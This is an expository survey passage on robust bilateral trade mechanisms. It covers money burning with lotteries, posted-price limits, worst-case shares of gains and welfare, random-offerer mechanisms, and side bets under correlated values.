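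Lotteries can make money burning worthwhile in bilateral trade too. In *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade*, Schwartz and Wen (2018) found a mechanism that yields larger expected gains than any posted price by making some sales happen with probability below 1. The values in their example are correlated, and they found no such example with independent values. Babaioff and colleagues have now shown that such mechanisms can also beat every posted price when values are independent, and that the advantage can be arbitrarily large.

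Their explanation starts with two pairs of seller and buyer values for which no single price allows trade in both. For example, suppose the object is worth $0 to the seller with probability 1/10 and $51 otherwise, and $100 to the buyer with probability 1/10 and $49 otherwise. The values are independent, and the designer wants his guarantees to hold for every value between $0 and $100, in case he is wrong about the distributions.

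The first best is $9.82. A price of $49 or less loses the sales between the $51 seller and the $100 buyer, and a price of $51 or more loses those between the $0 seller and the $49 buyer, so expected gains are at most $5.41 in either case. A deterministic mechanism could not arrange both kinds of sale even if it were allowed to burn money, because when the $0 seller met the $100 buyer, the buyer would pay at most $49 and the seller would receive at least $51.

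The following mechanism uses a lottery to avoid the deficit. The prices apply only if a sale takes place.

| | Buyer's value from $49 to just under $60 | Buyer's value $60 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's value up to $40 | Sale with probability 10/11; buyer pays $49, seller receives $40 | Certain sale; buyer pays $50, seller receives $50 |
| Seller's value above $40 and up to $51 | No sale | Sale with probability 10/11; buyer pays $60, seller receives $51 |

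For the certain sale, DSIC determines the payments in two parts. The buyer could have had the object with probability 10/11 by reporting $49, so she pays $49 for that part and $60 for the remaining 1/11. Likewise, the seller receives $51 for the first part and $40 for the second. The first part has a deficit of $2 and the second a surplus of $20, which cancel because the first part is ten times as likely. A deterministic mechanism has no second part to cover the deficit.

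In general, Babaioff and colleagues consider a sale with probability x at the profiles (s₁, b₁) and (s₂, b₂), where b₁ is below s₂, and a sale with a higher probability y at (s₁, b₂). The mechanism avoids a deficit if:

(s₂ − b₁)·x ≤ (b₂ − s₁)·(y − x)

Here the four values are $40, $49, $51 and $60, and y is 1, so x can be as high as 10/11. Under a lottery over posted prices, the two disjoint pairs' probabilities of trade can total at most 1.

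The mechanism burns $9 in each of the uncertain sales. Even after this loss, the traders expect to gain $7.55, 39% more than under the best posted price. But honesty is now optimal only on average over the lottery. If the $100 buyer knew the draw would produce a sale whatever she reported, she would claim $49 and save a dollar. Babaioff and colleagues point out that requiring honesty in every draw would make the mechanism a mixture of deterministic mechanisms, for which burning money is useless.

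Linking many such pairs in a chain makes the advantage arbitrarily large. The mechanism rounds the seller's report up and the buyer's down to a set of thresholds, and each step between the two rounded values multiplies the probability of a sale by the same factor. In an example with thresholds close to 3/8, 1/2 and 5/8, the factor is about 1.25. These thresholds divide the range of values into four intervals. A seller at the bottom of any interval and a buyer at its top trade with probability just over 1/2, so the four probabilities add up to about 2. With a lottery over posted prices, they add up to at most 1.

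If the seller's value is 0.2 and the buyer's is 0.7 in this example, they trade with probability 0.64. The buyer pays about 0.33 on average and the seller receives about 0.30, so they burn 0.03 and keep a combined gain of 0.29. A longer chain with carefully placed thresholds still allows trade with probability above 1/2 at every interval, while a posted price can serve only a few of the intervals.

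The proof uses extreme distributions. The seller's value is usually near a high threshold and the buyer's near a low one, so worthwhile sales are rare and most of the expected gains come from many separate ranges of values. For these distributions, the buyer and the seller each gain far more from the mechanism than from any posted price. But money burning does not guarantee a constant share of the first best across all distributions. In social welfare net of the burned money, its advantage over the best posted price is at most about 36%.

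Simulations by Drexl and Kleiner suggest that the advantage is usually small. In 6,000 allocation problems with two people and an unowned object, they compared the best deterministic mechanism with the best one that could use lotteries. The two were equally good in about 97% of the problems, and the largest difference was 0.9% of welfare. Whenever the lottery helped, the mechanism also burned money. These were not bilateral trade problems, and a small percentage of welfare can be a larger percentage of the gains from trade, but the simulations show that burning money helps little for many ordinary distributions.

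### Finitely many values

The deterministic argument does not require continuous values, so even with finitely many values, the designer has no alternative to posted prices unless he uses lotteries. Lotteries allow other mechanisms in the finite case because DSIC then puts only a lower limit on the information rents, and the equation that forced x to equal G(b) − G(s) becomes an inequality.

The example with values of $0 or $51 and $49 or $100 shows how much this can matter. If the designer is certain that no other values are possible, the following mechanism satisfies DSIC and ex-post IR with exact balance:

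- The $0 seller and the $49 buyer trade at $49 with probability 50/51.
- The $51 seller and the $100 buyer trade at $51 with probability 50/51.
- The $0 seller and the $100 buyer always trade at $50.

The $100 buyer gains $50 by reporting her value truthfully when she faces the $0 seller. If she claims $49 instead, she gains $51 with probability 50/51, so her expected gain is still $50. The $0 seller faces the same comparison. The mechanism's expected gains are $9.65, compared with $5.41 for the best posted price and $7.55 for the mechanism that burns money. Carroll's best DSIC mechanism uses the same freedom. In his example with equal probabilities, it yields $1.67, compared with $1.50 for the best posted price.

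*Robust bilateral trade with discrete types* (2018) shows that posted prices are not the only mechanisms with DSIC and ex-post IR when values are discrete. They are the only ones that also satisfy a property the paper calls allocation maximality. The paper finds numerically that a designer who is unsure of the probabilities can achieve less when restricted to posted prices, and that the size of the loss depends on the kind of uncertainty.

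A designer should be cautious about relying on such gains. In the example above, they depend on his knowing exactly which values are possible, and one of the main reasons for using dominant strategies is that he may not know much about the traders. If the seller's value could be anything from $0 to $51 and the buyer's anything from $49 to $100, he would have to specify the outcome for every pair of values in between, and each additional possible value would add incentive constraints.

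### Several goods or several traders

Hagen and Hernando-Veciana extend the deterministic result to a seller and a buyer who can trade several units of several goods. The seller's cost is convex and the buyer's value is concave, so additional units become more expensive to supply and less valuable to the buyer. Only the traders know the exact shapes of these functions.

DSIC, ex-post IR and exact balance again leave only posted prices, in an even more rigid form. An outsider fixes a basic bundle and its price, and the traders may exchange only certain multiples of it. Each trader says how many bundles they want to trade, and the two trade the smaller number. If the basic bundle is two pounds of coffee and one pound of sugar for $20, a buyer who wants three bundles and a seller who offers five trade three for $60. They can't trade coffee without sugar, even if both would prefer to.

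Hagen and Hernando-Veciana also consider an outsider who is willing to subsidise trade but worries about collusion. VCG is vulnerable to collusion. If the seller's value is 0.4 and the buyer's is 0.6, honest reports cost the outsider 0.2. If the traders instead report 0 and 1, the buyer pays nothing and the outsider pays the seller 1.

They therefore replace exact balance with two requirements: no joint misreport can make one trader better off without hurting the other, and the buyer never gets anything free. The outsider may now set different prices for the buyer and the seller, and the prices need not be proportional to quantity. The bundles need not be multiples of each other, but for any two of them, one must contain at least as much of every good as the other. Prices still cannot depend on the reports.

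For a single object, a deterministic mechanism that is safe from collusion sets one fixed price for the buyer and another for the seller. In the uniform example, the best pair has the buyer pay 1/3 and the seller receive 2/3. The expected gains from trade are then 4/27, or 89% of the first best, but the expected subsidy is the same amount. Even with unlimited outside money, such a mechanism cannot achieve efficient trade here.

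With more than two traders, the price can respond to reports again. Hagerty and Rogerson conjectured that posted prices might also be the only possibility in larger groups, but Yoon gives a counterexample with one seller and two buyers. The price is the lower of the two buyers' values, and the buyer with the higher value gets the object if the seller's value is below that price. The buyer who sets the price never trades, so the two who trade cannot influence it. All three have dominant strategies, and the budget balances exactly.

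If one seller and two buyers have values uniform between 0 and 1, Yoon's rule yields expected gains of 1/6, compared with a first best of 1/4. The best posted price yields about 0.192 if a coin toss decides between two willing buyers. Adding a minimum price of 1/2 to Yoon's rule raises its expected gains to 5/24, or about 0.208. The minimum doesn't change anyone's incentives, and the losing buyer's bid now provides useful information about the price. With only one buyer, there is no losing bid to use, so any information that could improve the price must come from someone who has a stake in it.

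## How much trade each set of guarantees can secure in the worst case

In the uniform example, the second best achieves 84% of the first best, and the best posted price achieves 75%. Other priors can produce much lower figures. Theorists compare sets of guarantees by how low these figures can go.

### Measuring the worst case

For a given set of guarantees and a pair of independent priors, a designer who knows the priors picks the mechanism that satisfies the guarantees and has the largest expected gains from trade. We divide those gains by the first-best expected gains. The worst-case share is the lowest value that this ratio takes or approaches as the priors vary. If it is 1/2, the designer can realise at least half of the first-best gains whatever the priors, and for some priors he can realise little or no more than half.

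Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, defends using ratios because they do not depend on scale. If values can be arbitrarily small or large, no mechanism can guarantee a positive dollar amount or limit the loss in dollars, but it may still guarantee a percentage. A ratio's value also depends on what counts as zero. Hartline sets zero at no trade, because the traders start there, and so he counts gains from trade instead of social welfare.

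Social welfare is a milder yardstick. If A is the seller's average value and G is the first-best gains, a mechanism that realises a share γ of the gains achieves this share of the best possible welfare:

(A + γG)/(A + G)

In the uniform example, A is 1/2 and G is 1/6, so the second best achieves 96% of the best possible welfare and the posted price 94%. Adding 10 to both traders' values would leave their incentives and the gains from trade unchanged, but even a mechanism that never led to trade would then achieve 98%.

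The table gives the worst-case shares for independent priors. Where two numbers appear, the exact share lies between them.

| Incentives | Participation | Budget | Share of first-best gains | Share of best possible welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIC | Interim IR | Any of the three conditions | 0.5 | 0.888 |
| DSIC | Ex-post IR | Balance on average | 0.5 | 0.888 |
| BIC, with or without a dominant strategy for one trader | Ex-post IR | Exact balance | 0.368 to 0.5 | 0.746 to 0.888 |
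| DSIC | Ex-post IR | No deficit | None | 0.738 to 0.888 |
| DSIC | Ex-post IR | Exact balance | None | 0.738 |

The first two rows agree because, when the budget only has to balance on average, every mechanism with BIC and interim IR has a counterpart with DSIC and ex-post IR.

### One half under Bayesian incentives

Liu and colleagues proved that the best mechanism satisfying BIC and interim IR secures exactly half of the first best in the worst case. Earlier work had placed this share between 0.317 and 0.736.

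An example with two values on each side shows where the loss comes from. The object is worth $0 to the seller with probability 1% and otherwise $399. It is worth $400 to the buyer with probability 1% and otherwise $1. The $0 seller meets the $400 buyer once in 10,000 encounters, and their $400 gain adds 4 cents to the average gain per encounter. Trades between the $0 seller and the $1 buyer, or the $399 seller and the $400 buyer, gain only $1 each, but they are far more common and together add about 2 cents.

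If all three kinds of sale happened, the information rents of the $400 buyer and the $0 seller would together average 8 cents, more than the 6 cents of gains from trade. So the designer can arrange the $1 sales only two thirds of the time, which leaves 89% of the first best.

In *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets*, Liu, Qin and Wang (2026) proved that the share never falls below 8/9 when each trader has two possible values. The minimum is 27/32 when one trader has two possible values and the other has three, and the share stays above 4/5 when one has two and the other has any finite number.

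With many values on both sides, the share can approach 1/2. In Liu and colleagues' example for the general case, the seller's value is exactly 0 with a small probability P and otherwise usually close to 1. The buyer's value is exactly 1 with the same probability and otherwise usually close to 0. In one version, the probability that the buyer's value is at least b is:

(9c/(9c + 10b))^0.9

Here c is a small positive number, and the seller's distribution is the mirror image. As c approaches zero, a sale between the seller with value 0 and a buyer with value b below 1 creates a gain of b and uses b/9 of the budget. Only the sale between the two extreme types produces a budget surplus. The table shows expected amounts divided by P², the probability that the two extreme types meet.

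| Who trades | First-best gains | Effect on the budget if all these sales take place | Second-best gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller with value 0 and buyer with value 1 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| One of these two and an intermediate type | 18 | −2 | 9 |
| Two intermediate types | 0.7 | Costs more than the gains | 0 |

The surplus from the first row pays for half of the sales in the second. The designer keeps the sales with larger gains and gives up those with gains below about 1/1000, which are so common that they account for half of the row's gains. Second-best gains are therefore 10, or 51% of the first-best gains of 19.7. Replacing 9, 10 and 0.9 in the formula with n, n + 1 and n/(n + 1) gives second-best gains of n + 1 and first-best gains close to 2(n + 1), so the share approaches 1/2 as n grows.

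Liu and colleagues prove that the share never falls below 1/2 by counting each dollar of budget surplus as λ dollars of gains, the same method that gave the second best in the uniform example. For each λ, the designer maximises the total of gains and weighted surplus, and may run a deficit. The second best equals the smallest of these maxima over all λ, so it is enough to find, for every λ, a trading rule whose total is at least half of the first best.

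The construction first smooths the seller's distribution, then builds a single rule meant to work against every buyer distribution. This requirement splits into one inequality for each buyer value, so the construction moves up through these values in order. Each step starts with the sales arranged for the previous value. If the inequality fails, sales by the lowest-value sellers are added until it holds.

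Each added sale increases the rents of all higher-value buyers, which makes the later inequalities harder to satisfy. Liu and colleagues nevertheless prove by contradiction that the procedure never fails. If it did, there would be a shortest case in which it failed, but they show how to turn that case into a shorter one that also fails.

The worst case improves if the buyer's distribution has no long upper tail. A common way to ensure this is to require a monotone hazard rate, which means that the density at a value b, divided by the probability of a value above b, never falls as b rises. The uniform and exponential distributions satisfy this condition. *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets* puts the worst-case share at about 0.725 for such buyers, with no restriction on the seller. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) established that the general figure of 1/2 also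 holds in larger markets where many buyers and sellers pair off.

### Why dominant strategies secure no fixed share

With DSIC, ex-post IR and exact budget balance, the designer can only post a price or draw one at random. Hartline credits Liad Blumrosen and Shahar Dobzinski with showing that, for some priors, every posted price realises an arbitrarily small share of the first best.

A price produces a sale only at profiles where it lies between s and b. Suppose that almost all of the first-best gains come from m profiles that contribute equally, and that the intervals from s to b at these profiles do not overlap. Any price then lies in at most one of these intervals, so it realises at most about 1/m of the gains. Babaioff and colleagues point out that the same limit applies to a lottery over prices.

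Independent priors can produce this pattern if most sellers have high values and most buyers have low ones. Suppose the seller's value is $0, $10, $20 and so on up to $90, with each value ten times as likely as the one below it. The buyer's value is $9, $19, $29 and so on up to $99, with each value a tenth as likely as the one below it. The ten pairs with a gain of $9, such as $0 and $9 or $50 and $59, are equally likely because the tenfold changes in the two probabilities cancel. Pairs with larger gains are much less likely. The best posted price realises about 13% of the first best, slightly more than 1/10 because it also allows a few trades with larger gains. With more values on each side, the share falls towards zero.

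Babaioff and colleagues proved that allowing the buyer to pay more than the seller receives does not help in the worst case, even if the difference counts as part of the gains. The rules that set the probability of a sale at (b − s)ᵏ show why. Under DSIC, they avoid a deficit only if k is at least 1, so the probability has to rise at least in proportion to the gain. A sale with a hundredth of the largest possible gain can then happen at most one time in a hundred.

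Other rules can favour particular small sales, but Babaioff and colleagues show that a similar limit applies on average. If a mechanism arranges many small sales across the whole range of values with substantial probability, it must arrange larger sales with a higher average probability, and still larger ones with a higher probability again. After enough steps, the required probability would exceed 1, which is impossible. When such small sales make up almost all of the first best, the mechanism therefore realises almost none of it.

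### Shares of social welfare

A posted price does secure a fixed share of social welfare. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* that the best price always achieves more than 0.738024 of the best possible welfare, and that no higher share can be guaranteed. In the hardest cases, the buyer's value is almost always ordinary but has a tiny chance of being enormous, while the seller's value is spread over the ordinary range. A low price therefore excludes many sellers, but raising it loses the buyers with ordinary values.

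Lin and colleagues also calculated the share of the gains that the best price secures for a fixed ratio of potential gains to the seller's average value. The last column below converts their figures into welfare.

| First-best gains as a multiple of the seller's average value | Worst-case share of gains | Same outcome as a share of welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 64% | 74% |
| 1 | 54% | 77% |
| 1/10 | 36% | 94% |
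| 1/100 | 26% | 99% |

As the potential gains shrink, the share of gains falls towards zero while the share of welfare rises towards 100%. The priors that cause the largest proportional loss of gains from trade therefore cause very little proportional loss of welfare, and the welfare guarantee of 0.738 is compatible with losing nearly all of the gains.

Dobzinski and Shaulker raised the guaranteed share of welfare to at least 0.746 by letting the buyer make an offer subject to a minimum price. This mechanism gives only the seller a dominant strategy. Without the minimum price, buyer offers guarantee only 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632.

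Letting the seller make the offer would be worse still. Suppose that the object is worth nothing to him and that the buyer's value is at least t with probability 1/t, for every t from $1 to $1,000. Every price in this range earns him $1 on average, so he loses nothing by asking for $1,000. Expected welfare is then $1, compared with $7.91 if they always traded, and raising the $1,000 limit would lower the share of possible welfare achieved even further.

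The minimum price for buyer offers must be high enough to stop high-value buyers from offering too little, but low enough not to exclude buyers who should trade. Dobzinski and Shaulker show that a designer who knows only the seller's distribution can choose a minimum that achieves at least 0.71 of the best possible welfare for every value the buyer might have. A single posted price chosen with the same information guarantees no more than 1/2. The designer must also know the buyer's distribution to reach 0.746. The exact worst-case share for mechanisms that give one trader a dominant strategy is still unknown.

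*Sharp Second-Best Welfare in Bilateral and Matching Markets* (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2026) reports that the worst-case share of welfare under BIC and interim IR is about 0.888, rising to about 0.911 if the buyer's distribution has a monotone hazard rate. These figures do not follow from the corresponding shares of gains, because the worst-case priors are different. In the paper's example with a share of gains near 1/2, the seller's value is almost always close to 1 and the expected gains are tiny, so the loss of welfare is negligible.

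### Offers by a randomly chosen trader

Suppose a coin toss decides which trader makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and that trader chooses the offer with the highest expected profit, given their own value and the distribution of the other's value. This mechanism guarantees at least a fixed share of the gains from trade and satisfies BIC, ex-post IR and exact balance. In the uniform example, it realises 75% of the first best, the same as a posted price of 1/2.

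Letting one trader make the other an offer can do much better than a posted price. In the example with ten values on each side, a buyer with value $59 does best to offer $50. Offering $40 would raise her gain from $9 to $19 but make acceptance ten times less likely. Every other buyer similarly offers the highest seller value below her own, and every seller asks for the lowest buyer value above his. All worthwhile sales therefore take place, whichever trader makes the offer, whereas the best posted price achieves only 13%.

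Brustle and colleagues proved that random offers always realise at least half of the second best. Hartline gives a short proof, which he attributes to Ilya Segal. Making the best take-it-or-leave-it offer gives a trader at least as much expected gain as any mechanism the other trader would willingly join. So whoever makes the offer, buyer or seller, expects at least what they would gain under the second-best mechanism. Each makes the offer half of the time, so together they expect at least half of the second-best total.

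This bound is tight because a trader may choose a very greedy offer. Suppose everyone knows that the object is worth $100 to the buyer, and the seller accepts a price of p with probability 1/(100 − p), up to a price of $99. The buyer expects to gain $1 from any offer in this range, so offering nothing is as good for her as any other offer. If she offers nothing, the total gain averages $1. A seller who makes the offer asks for $100 and realises all of the gains, which average $5.61. Random offers therefore achieve 59% of the second best, and this share falls towards 50% as the buyer's value rises.

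Since the second best is at least half of the first best, random offers secure at least a quarter of the first best. Hartline also presents a direct proof of this, based on offers that the traders could make but need not. For a buyer with value b, let h be the median of the seller values below b, and let F_S(t) again be the probability that the seller's value is at most t. The first-best gains are the integral of F_S(t) from 0 to b, which we split at h:

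- By offering h, the buyer would earn (b − h)·F_S(b)/2, which is at least half of the part above h.
- Each seller could ask for a price that twice as many sellers would accept as would accept his own value. Averaged over sellers, this would earn at least half of the part below h.

The offers the traders actually choose are at least as profitable. Each side makes the offer half the time, so together they earn at least a quarter of the first best.

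*Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) narrowed the range for the worst-case share to between 1/π (about 0.318) and 0.460. Bei, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *The Power of Simple Mechanisms*, then raised the lower bound to 1/e (about 0.368). They rank buyers from the highest value down and sellers from the lowest value up. They then shrink the set of worthwhile sales by multiplying the two ranks by random factors whose product is always 1/e. The edges of the smaller set correspond to prices the traders could offer, and the average profit from these prices is exactly 1/e of the first best.

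Shang and Chen (2026), in *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, lowered the upper bound to about 0.437. They start with a distribution of seller values that leads buyers to make very low offers, then repeatedly place a scaled-down copy of the distribution at its own lowest value, so that the losses at different scales add up. Because their bound is below 1/2, random offers secure less than the best BIC mechanism.

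### Ordinary priors

These worst cases are contrived. In the example with ten values on each side, a sale is worthwhile in only about nine encounters out of a billion. Such priors are not a realistic basis for designing a marketplace. Under the uniform prior, the second best secures 84% of the possible gains from trade, only nine percentage points more than the 75% secured by a posted price.

In 2008, Preston McAfee proved a bound for a broad class of more ordinary priors. If the seller's median value is no higher than the buyer's, any price between the two medians realises at least half of the first best. *Fixed Price Approximability of the Optimal Gain From Trade* (2017) generalises this by showing that any price realises at least a share q of the first best, where q is the smaller of the probability that the seller accepts the price and the probability that the buyer does.

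The guarantee follows from a bound on the gain from a worthwhile sale, which is at most the amount by which b exceeds the price plus the amount by which s falls below it, with negative amounts counted as zero. At this price, the buyer collects the first amount whenever the seller accepts, and the seller collects the second whenever the buyer accepts. Since the values are independent, the traders together collect at least a share q of the sum on average. For a price of 1/2 in the uniform example, q is 1/2, so the guaranteed share is 50%, while the actual share is 75%.

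McAfee's condition is plausible when people have already sorted themselves into sellers and buyers, as when someone who has stopped playing advertises a piano and someone who wants to learn replies. It is less plausible for an unsolicited offer on a family home, because most owners value their home more than most passers-by do. Even then, a posted price fails badly only when worthwhile sales are very rare. Hartline reports that the share it can secure falls only logarithmically as the probability of a worthwhile sale declines.

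### What the designer has to know about the priors

All the worst-case shares in the table assume that the designer knows both priors. He needs both priors to decide which sales happen and to balance the budget on average.

Shi, Liu and Wan (2026), in *Sample Complexity of the Second-Best Bilateral Trade*, consider a designer who has only a sample of past values from each side of the market. The mechanism that performs best in the sample might run a deficit under the true priors, so they require the chosen mechanism to run a budget surplus in the sample large enough to absorb the likely sampling error.

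Suppose that values lie between 0 and h and that virtual values rise with true values. To come within a fraction a of the second best, the designer needs a sample from each side of roughly this size, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors:

h/(a² × second best)

In the uniform example, this is about 700 values for a loss of 10% and 2,800 for a loss of 5%. If the second best were only a thousandth of the range of values, limiting the loss to 10% would require about 100,000 values.

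Shi and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better by constructing two pairs of priors that are hard to tell apart from a sample. Any mechanism that avoids a deficit under one pair loses a significant part of the gains under the other. If the sales that distinguish the two pairs are rare, the second best is small and most observations contain no useful information. The sample must also consist of true values, which past bids reveal only if earlier traders had a reason to bid honestly.

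A posted price requires less information if the aim is social welfare. In *Improved Approximation Ratios of Fixed-Price Mechanisms in Bilateral Trades*, Liu, Ren and Wang (2023) found that a designer who knows only the buyer's distribution can draw the price at random and guarantee the same share of the optimal welfare as one who knows both distributions.

With random offers, the designer does not need to know the priors, because the traders use their own knowledge when they choose their offers. Hartline contrasts this with direct mechanisms in which the traders report only their values. The designer cannot guarantee any fixed share of the second best with such a mechanism if he must choose it without knowing the priors and honesty must be an equilibrium whatever they are. The revelation principle does not help, because he would need to know the priors to work out which offers the traders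 would have made.

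## Correlated values and interdependent values

So far, the traders' values have been independent, and each trader has known exactly what the object is worth to him or her. Both assumptions fail in many ordinary sales. The owner of a house and a potential buyer follow the same news about local prices, so when the owner's value is high, the buyer's is more likely to be high too. The seller of a used car knows things about it that would change how much the buyer thinks it is worth.

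In the first case, the values are correlated, and a designer can use one trader's report to check the other's.

### Side bets on the other trader's report

In *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*, Kosenok and Severinov (2002) explain that the designer adds to the terms of trade a lottery whose outcome depends on the other trader's report. The lottery is worth zero on average to a trader who reports honestly, but a liar expects to lose because he has to accept a bet designed for someone with different beliefs. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean developed this idea in the 1980s, and Preston McAfee and Philip Reny extended it to continuous values in 1992.

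Myerson's example, with values of $0 or $80 for the seller and $20 or $100 for the buyer, shows how this works. When the values are independent, efficient trade needs an average subsidy of at least $5. Suppose instead that the two low values tend to occur together, and so do the two high values. Each value still has probability one half, but a trader with a low value now meets another low value 55% of the time, and a trader with a high value meets another high value 55% of the time. The designer sets these prices:

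- The $0 seller and the $20 buyer trade at $20.
- The $0 seller and the $100 buyer trade at $50.
- The $80 seller and the $100 buyer trade at $80.

At these prices, the $0 seller expects $33.50 if he is honest and $36 if he claims $80. The $100 buyer has the same incentive to claim $20. So the designer requires a seller who reports $80 or a buyer who reports $20 to bet with a financier that the two reports will be both low or both high. The trader wins $11.25 if they are and loses $13.75 if they aren't.

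An honest $80 seller wins 55% of the time and breaks even on average. A $0 seller who claims $80 wins only 45% of the time and expects to lose $2.50, which cancels his gain from lying. The same holds for the $100 buyer. Every worthwhile sale takes place, no type expects a loss, and the financier breaks even on average. The mechanism is BIC and interim IR, and it achieves the first best of $33.50.

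The method works whenever the priors satisfy the Crémer–McLean condition, which requires that no type of a trader has beliefs about the other trader that are a weighted average of the beliefs of the first trader's other types. Independent values violate it because all of a trader's types then have the same beliefs. In the two-value example, any correlation satisfies it. With large enough bets, the designer doesn't have to leave the traders any information rents and could keep all the gains from trade.

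Side bets can also preserve dominant strategies. The designer can run VCG and add a side payment for each trader that depends only on the other's report. In the example, the buyer pays an extra $129.25 if the seller reports $80 and receives $95.75 if he reports $0. The seller pays $129.25 if the buyer reports $20 and receives $95.75 if she reports $100. Neither trader can influence their own side payment, so honesty remains a dominant strategy. Each type expects to keep half of its VCG gain, and the expected side payments cover the expected VCG deficit of $33.50.

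### What the traders can lose

When the $80 seller meets the $20 buyer, they don't trade and both lose their bets. With a 55% chance of matching values, each loses $13.75. In the dominant-strategy version, each loses $129.25, although the object is worth at most $100 to anyone.

The losses grow as the correlation weakens. An honest trader and a liar then have almost the same chance of winning the bet, so the stakes must be higher to deter lying. The table shows the bets for different probabilities of matching values. The last column gives the smallest average subsidy that efficient trade requires under BIC and ex-post IR.

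| Chance that the values match | Trader wins if the reports match | Trader loses if they don't | Smallest average subsidy under ex-post IR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No bet works | No bet works | $5.00 |
| 50.1% | $1,235 | $1,240 | $4.95 |
| 51% | $110.25 | $114.75 | $4.50 |
| 55% | $11.25 | $13.75 | $2.50 |
| 60% | No bet needed | No bet needed | $0 |

To derive the last column, let m be the chance that the values match. Under ex-post IR, an $80 seller must receive at least $80 in any sale and can't be charged if there is no sale. A $0 seller can therefore earn at least 80(1 − m) dollars on average by claiming $80, so he must earn at least that much by reporting honestly. The $100 buyer must also earn at least 80(1 − m) dollars on average. Each of these types occurs half of the time, so total rents average at least 80(1 − m) dollars. The gains from trade average 50 − 30m dollars, which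 leaves a shortfall of at least 30 − 50m dollars.

Requiring ex-post participation never reduces trade when values are independent and the budget balances on average, but it can when values are correlated. When the chance of a match is 55%, efficient trade is possible under interim IR but not under ex-post IR, whether the designer requires dominant strategies or only BIC.

The bets also depend on precise beliefs. If the true chance of a match is 51% but the $80 seller thinks the values are independent, he expects to lose $2.25 and refuses to take part. Kosenok and Severinov acknowledge that the method assumes a one-to-one relationship between a person's value for an object and their beliefs about others. They find this plausible for firms competing for mineral rights, since a firm's estimate of the deposit affects both its own profit and its expectations of its rivals. It is less plausible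 for two house buyers who value a home equally but have heard different rumours about the owner. A trader must also be risk neutral and able to pay, and few people would stake $1,240 on the sale of a $100 object to remove a temptation worth $4.95.

### Bets without a financier

In these examples, a financier takes the other side of every bet. If the budget has to balance exactly, the traders can only bet against each other, which doesn't help in the two-value example. The bets there require both traders to lose when the $80 seller meets the $20 buyer, but without a financier, one trader's loss is the other's gain.

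Let p be what the $20 buyer pays the $0 seller, and q what the $100 buyer pays the $80 seller. The $80 seller and the $20 buyer must each expect no loss, and adding these conditions gives q − p ≥ 60. The $0 seller and the $100 buyer must each prefer honesty, and adding these conditions gives q − p ≤ 100m. Any payment the traders make without a sale cancels out of both sums. Efficient trade with exact balance is therefore possible only if m is at least 60%, and in that case the traders don't need bets.

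Kosenok and Severinov show that, in general, exact balance requires a condition they call identifiability as well as the Crémer–McLean condition. Identifiability means that whenever the reports follow a different distribution from the one honesty would produce, some participant has a report that a lie by that participant alone could not explain. The designer can then pay the proceeds of the bets to participants who cannot have caused the discrepancy.

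The two-value example fails this test. If the seller ignored his value and reported $0 or $80 by coin toss, all four pairs of reports would be equally common, and the same would be true if the buyer chose her report by coin toss. The designer could see that something was wrong but could not tell whom to reward. Kosenok and Severinov state that identifiability always fails for two participants with the same number of types, and conjecture that it also fails when the numbers differ.

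If both conditions hold, the designer can implement any rule with nonnegative expected gains while satisfying BIC, interim IR and exact balance, and can divide those gains among the types in any way. If either condition fails, efficiency is impossible for some preferences.

With at least three participants, almost every prior satisfies both conditions, provided no participant has more types than there are combinations of the others' types. With exactly three participants, the theorem also requires one of them to have at least three types. If all three have only two types, Kosenok and Severinov still show that at least 88% of randomly drawn priors satisfy identifiability.

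One of their examples has two sellers and two buyers, each with two possible values. With independent values, efficient trade can be impossible for the same reason as in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. It becomes possible with any small shift of probability in the designer's prior between the value profile with the largest potential gains from trade and the one with the smallest.

Having one participant finance the others' bets does not guarantee participation. If the bets don't depend on his report, he has no reason to distort it, but his own value still helps him predict how the bets will turn out. For some values, he would expect to pay out more than he collected, so he would refuse to take part. This simpler arrangement would work if participation did not have to be guaranteed.

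### Vetoes with correlated types

Even with a financier, the bets work only if the traders have to pay when they lose. If they can walk away after hearing the result, an $80 seller will refuse to pay the $13.75, and a $0 seller will claim $80, planning to refuse as well.

Compte and Jehiel studied bargaining in which the parties keep a right to quit or veto the outcome. Galavotti and colleagues report that Compte and Jehiel concluded inefficiency is inevitable in that model, even when types are correlated. With independent values, the second best can still be achieved when parties have a right to quit, as in the uniform example. When values are correlated, the bets can raise the benchmark under interim IR to the first best, but a veto rules out those bets.

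Correlation can still help without bets. In the two-value example, if the values match at least 60% of the time, the three prices above make honesty optimal. Nobody trades at a loss, and nobody gains by lying and then refusing a bad price. Strong correlation gives the $0 seller less reason to claim $80, since he is less likely to meet the $100 buyer who would pay that much.

### Worst cases under correlation

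With independent values, the designer can always find a posted price that achieves about 74% of the possible welfare. Correlation removes this guarantee. Suppose there are ten possible pairs of values: $1 for the seller and $99 for the buyer, $100 and $9,900, $10,000 and $990,000, and so on. Each pair is a hundredth as likely as the one before, so all ten contribute equally to expected welfare. Any single price allows trade for at most one pair, and the best price achieves about 11% of the possible welfare.

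*Bilateral Trade with Correlated Values* (Dobzinski and Shaulker, 2023) proves that when the traders' values are correlated, no exactly balanced mechanism with dominant strategies for both traders guarantees any fixed share of welfare. But a take-it-or-leave-it offer from the buyer still guarantees 1 − 1/e of welfare, or about 63%. In the example with ten pairs, every sale takes place, because the buyer can infer the seller's value from her own and offers just enough for him to accept.

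The guarantee is the same as for independent values because the proof applies to each buyer value separately. A buyer with value $100 knows how likely sellers are to accept each price, given her own value. If many sellers with values far below $100 refused her offer, she would profit by raising it. The sellers who refuse must therefore tend to have fairly high values, which limits the welfare loss.

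In the worst case, a seller accepts an offer of p dollars with probability 36.79/(100 − p), up to a price of $63.21. Every offer in this range earns the buyer $36.79 on average, so she does as well by offering $0 as by offering more. If she offers $0, she gets the object 37% of the time, and expected welfare is $63.21 instead of $100.

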